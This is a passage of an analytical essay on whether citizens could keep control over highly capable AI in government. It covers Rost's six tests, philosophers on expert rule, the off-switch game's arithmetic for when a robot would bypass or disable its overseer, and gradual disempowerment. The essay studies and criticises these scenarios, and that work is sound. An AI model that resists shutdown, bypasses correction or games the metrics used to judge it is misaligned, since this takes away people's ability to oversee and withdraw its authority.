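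This argument is persuasive for consultations, where a poor guess does limited harm and can be ignored. But it assumes that absent people would set up an agent. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) notes that about one in ten Dutch voters uses a proxy in national elections, but that no study shows that people who would otherwise abstain delegate when a real election lets them. PolicyEd's *Liquid Democracy* (2025) lists low participation among the problems of liquid democracy in practice.

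An older way to hear from absent people is to ask a random sample of them. A landlord or a ministry could telephone 200 tenants without building 20,000 agents. The two methods can also be combined. In the Brazilian data, adding a language model's predictions to a random sample gave a better estimate of everyone's preferences than the sample alone. The tenants in the sample would speak for themselves, and the model would fill in answers to questions they had no time for. In a binding vote, the model would still be deciding for people who had never authorised it, so an agent should abstain when its prediction of its owner's view is uncertain, until she answers.

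## Would citizens keep control over AI systems far more capable than they are?

Denise's ministry can find its model's wrongful refusals because experienced staff can decide the same claims by hand. When the staff and the model disagree, the ministry assumes the staff are right. Suppose a later system judges claims much better than anyone at the ministry, and also advises on rents, building permits and the level of the allowance. If staff recheck 200 of its refusals and disagree with 24, the mistakes in those 24 cases might be the system's or the staff's.

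Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that governors and governed have roughly similar minds, so that a citizen, judge or member of parliament who makes enough effort can follow what those in power are doing.

### Six tests for an AI with public authority

Rost examines what depends on this assumption by imagining an AI far more capable than any human institution across many areas of government. The arrangement is otherwise cautious. The AI has a single job, such as checking that states keep to a treaty, and elected bodies keep all their other powers. Humans can legally suspend or dissolve the AI, its authority needs regular renewal, and it at least tries to do what its mandate requires. Rost applies six tests to it, after trying each one on an existing institution.

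| Test | What it asks | Present-day or historical example | Result for the far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept the reasons for its authority? | A secret risk score in American sentencing | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone impose consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, whose term was six months at most | Depends on technical progress |
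| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

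The failure on legitimacy arises when no human could follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it, which is the case that Rost thinks existing theory can't handle. Disclosure would not help there, although it would fix ordinary secrecy. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they were warned about its limits, even though its maker kept the workings secret. Non-domination fails for a similar reason to legitimacy, since a legal right to overrule the AI is little use to people who can't tell when to exercise it or can't make it effective.

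Subsidiarity and resilience look easier to protect through institutional design. If an AI sets housing allowances well, people will soon ask it to set rents too. Parliament may voluntarily give it more powers, a crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and the boundary between housing and planning was never clear. An independent body that enforces the mandate could limit some of this expansion. Several AI systems that check one another would also be less fragile than a single one.

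Rost observes that separate checks can begin to fail together. Suppose that a court, a parliamentary committee and an audit office would each notice a serious fault half the time. If they work independently, all three miss the fault in only one case in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%). But if none of them can understand the system and all three rely on the same technical report, they all miss any fault that is missing from the report. If half of such faults are missing, half go unnoticed despite the three oversight bodies. According to Rost, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on the ability to evaluate the AI independently, so losing that ability weakens all of them at once.

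Part of the argument is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" only once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work. In reply to a related charge of circularity, Rost points out that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the tests aren't rigged, but it doesn't show that the gap would become radical for any real AI. Even if a system devised a hospital rota that no planner could have found, a nurse could still check that everybody gets two days off. The argument is stronger for decisions about interest rates or energy policy, where results take years to appear and have many other causes.

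### Central banks and courts

Governments already delegate to people who know much more than they do. Most members of parliament couldn't build a central bank's forecasting model, but they can see whether inflation is near its target, question the governor in public and wait for a chance to appoint another. They can also change the bank's mandate without understanding interest rates better than its staff do. New Zealand's parliament added an employment goal to its central bank's inflation mandate in 2018, and a later parliament removed that goal in 2023.

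Legislators can overrule courts in much the same way. In 1964 the House of Lords held that the British government owed an oil company compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma during the Second World War. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to such compensation, even for past losses. Constitutional courts are harder to overrule, because changing a constitution usually takes more than an ordinary majority.

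These examples weaken Rost's argument somewhat, since they show that people can change a mandate without matching the expertise of whoever carries it out. But people still need to know whether the institution obeyed. Voters know less than a central bank or a court, but many outsiders know about as much. University economists can criticise the bank's forecasts, and the losing side's lawyers can challenge the reasoning in a judgment. If an AI were far more capable than people, its only equally able critics might be other AI systems, which may share its blind spots.

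### Could good results justify a delegation that citizens cannot withdraw?

Some citizens might not mind losing the power to dismiss an AI that governed much better than people do. Political philosophers considered this kind of trade-off long before it became relevant to AI.

Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, discusses the oldest version of such a delegation, Plato's proposal to give power to guardians who know the public good and devote themselves to it. He replies that relying on experts is different from giving them final control. A patient can follow her doctor's advice without letting the doctor decide whether she has an operation. Governing also means choosing between good ends that conflict, and scientific knowledge is never enough to make those choices. Even wise guardians would probably abuse their power within a few years or generations, and Dahl asks how anybody would then remove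 them.

Dahl's argument against rule by experts depends partly on facts about human beings. He concludes that no adults are so much better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority, but this conclusion doesn't cover AI systems. An AI might know more than any human expert, and it has no relatives to favor. But its knowledge wouldn't settle how many wrong payments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal, and it might be harder to remove than a human. On Dahl's view, good results could justify letting an AI decide claims, but not giving it the last word on policy.

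In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them any right to rule. He calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, a justification for coercing people has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many that are wrong but none that are crazy or vicious. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he rejects giving economists extra votes because reasonable citizens could doubt that the economists know best.

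Results do matter to Estlund. He thinks a jury's verdict binds us even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer and reasonable people can agree that they do. Democracy must likewise do better than chance and be the best of the generally acceptable procedures, though it needn't be the most accurate of all. If an AI system's record were so good that no reasonable person doubted it, the objection would seem to lose much of its force. People might agree that widely about a system that adds up incomes, but they probably wouldn't about one that chooses the score at which the ministry refuses a claim. Their agreement would also rest on the record so far, which is a reason to keep using the system while it performs well but a poor reason to give up the power to stop using it.

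In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. His answer, the "service conception", has two main conditions. Following the authority must help people do what they already have reason to do better than relying on their own judgement would, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. A hiker in fog should follow a good mountain guide, even if she can't reconstruct the guide's reasoning. By the same logic, a very accurate AI might have authority over housing claims even if nobody understood it.

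Critics think this permits too much. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the first condition doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses his complaint that the condition doesn't rule out rational and expert dictators. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff argues that an expert's orders are no help if working out whom to obey, or what the orders require, is as hard as solving the original problem.

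Even on Raz's terms, an authority is justified only while it provides the service. Citizens who can't withdraw a delegation are therefore relying on the AI to always provide it. Citizens also have to notice if it stops, and Rost warns that a very capable AI could foresee and influence the figures they use to judge it.

For Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, good results don't answer the complaint, because one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will in the other's choices, even if it never does. In his example, a worker can voice her political opinions, but only by permission of an employer who could fire her for them. Free people, in his account, can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. An AI that always paid Denise correctly, but that nobody could overrule if it stopped, would leave her in the worker's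 position.

The complaint doesn't apply to every kind of software. Pettit says that a dominating agent must be aware of its power, which a scoring model is not, so in Denise's present case only the ministry and its supplier could be dominating agents. He also contrasts his view with Niko Kolodny's objection to people being set beneath other people. That objection would not apply to an AI as such, though it would apply to anyone who ruled through one. Pettit doesn't demand complete protection, because the fear of losing others' respect can be enough to restrain the powerful. Public disapproval probably wouldn't restrain an AI unless its designers had made it care about that disapproval.

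### The off-switch game

A right to withdraw the delegation is useful only if the system lets people exercise it. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, alter it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed when a system would have a reason to allow this.

In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass its human overseer, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, whether the robot or the human does it. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

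Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human judges perfectly, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

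If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4.

The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better only when e is less than 1 − p, so the robot has a reason to defer only if its overseer makes mistakes less often than the robot would alone. If the robot is 99% sure of its plan, it does better by acting than by waiting for an overseer who is wrong 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. A far more capable system might likewise have no reason to defer to voters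 if, by its own estimate, they make mistakes more often than it does.

The result depends heavily on the robot's goal. A robot that was certain its only goal was to minimise overpayments would gain nothing from the human's opinion, and being switched off would just stop it from succeeding. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The model also has a single human, whereas citizens disagree about what is best. And it assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only further source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

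A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), allowed for any pattern of beliefs and human error and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. It kept the assumption about the robot's goal. Designers could try to preserve deference by making a system less certain of its judgment, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it can choose from many actions.

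AI companies have tried to make their models' deference to humans depend less on the models' doubts about their own judgement. Anthropic's constitution asks its Claude models to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when they are confident that they are right. A model may object or decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals of their own. This approach is sensible given the arithmetic above, because deference based only on doubt would fade as models improved. But these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and training may not produce that behaviour. Rost calls it an open research question whether a system capable of resisting correction can be made to accept it.

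Corrigibility does not guarantee democratic control either. A fully corrigible system accepts correction from whoever controls it, which could be a company, or a minister who has lost an election and does not want to leave office.

### If governments need their citizens less

Today, such a minister is restrained partly by needing many people's help to govern, since some of them would refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint without any system seizing power. Governments heed citizens because citizens vote, but also because the state needs them to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If AI took over most of these roles, elections could continue while governments had less to lose by ignoring voters. Better surveillance could also let a state stop protests before they grew. Countries and companies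 that kept humans in these roles might fall behind those that didn't, so few would want to be the first to limit their use of AI.

The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison and proposes taxing the use of AI models by the token, the small unit of text they process. It argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates its case when it says most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The tax would also make the state more dependent on AI for its income, which is the problem the paper describes. It would protect citizens better if the law gave each of them a share of the revenue that ministers couldn't easily withhold.

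The evidence from oil states is also disputed. Norway has remained a democracy despite enormous oil revenues, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed many countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

Pensioners are another difficult case for the argument, because they do little paid work, yet politicians court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a vote has force only because officials and soldiers would refuse to serve a government that ignored the result. If so, automating the army and the police threatens democracy more than automating warehouses does, and a parliament worried about its leverage should address military and police automation first.

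Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that all of humanity would lose power in this way unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what people wanted. He argues that people would still own the companies and could tax the AI's earnings. The heads of governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders would be few enough to coordinate. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. But he accepts that power might become concentrated in a small number of owners, executives and officials. That would be bad enough for Denise, because she can't dismiss a few dozen powerful people any more easily than an AI.

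*Also very rough response*, a reply from the paper's side, questions whether formal power would remain real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose power quietly: Charles I was executed. Davidson asked why leaders who saw their power slipping away would not simply change the AI's goals. The exchange leaves that question open, but it makes a good point about ordinary people's dependence on government: someone who loses her savings but can still work will probably manage, whereas someone who lives entirely on state payments or investments depends on the government to protect that income.

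Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that such scenarios describe trends that reinforce one another but hardly mention the people who would organise against them. Citizens respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause a major political conflict well before the technology made anyone powerless. Protest may work best before the changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The English students whose protests got their exam grades changed in four days faced a government that needed their parents' votes and had no automated police.

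Davidson expects people to understand a gradual problem better as it develops, and to use AI to help solve it. Whether they have time depends on how fast AI capabilities grow, and experts have kept shortening their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Rost cites a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate for a 50% chance of it was 2047, down from 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The answers vary a good deal with the wording of the question, and AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that even the 2023 estimate is a poor guide to what researchers would say now.

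How fast AI advances matters less than whether the means of checking it keep up. A ministry could measure that without a forecast. When staff disagree with the system about a claim, they can often find out whether the system was right, for instance by visiting the claimant's flat. If the share of disagreements they can settle falls year after year, the ministry is losing its ability to oversee the system, even if complaints are falling too.
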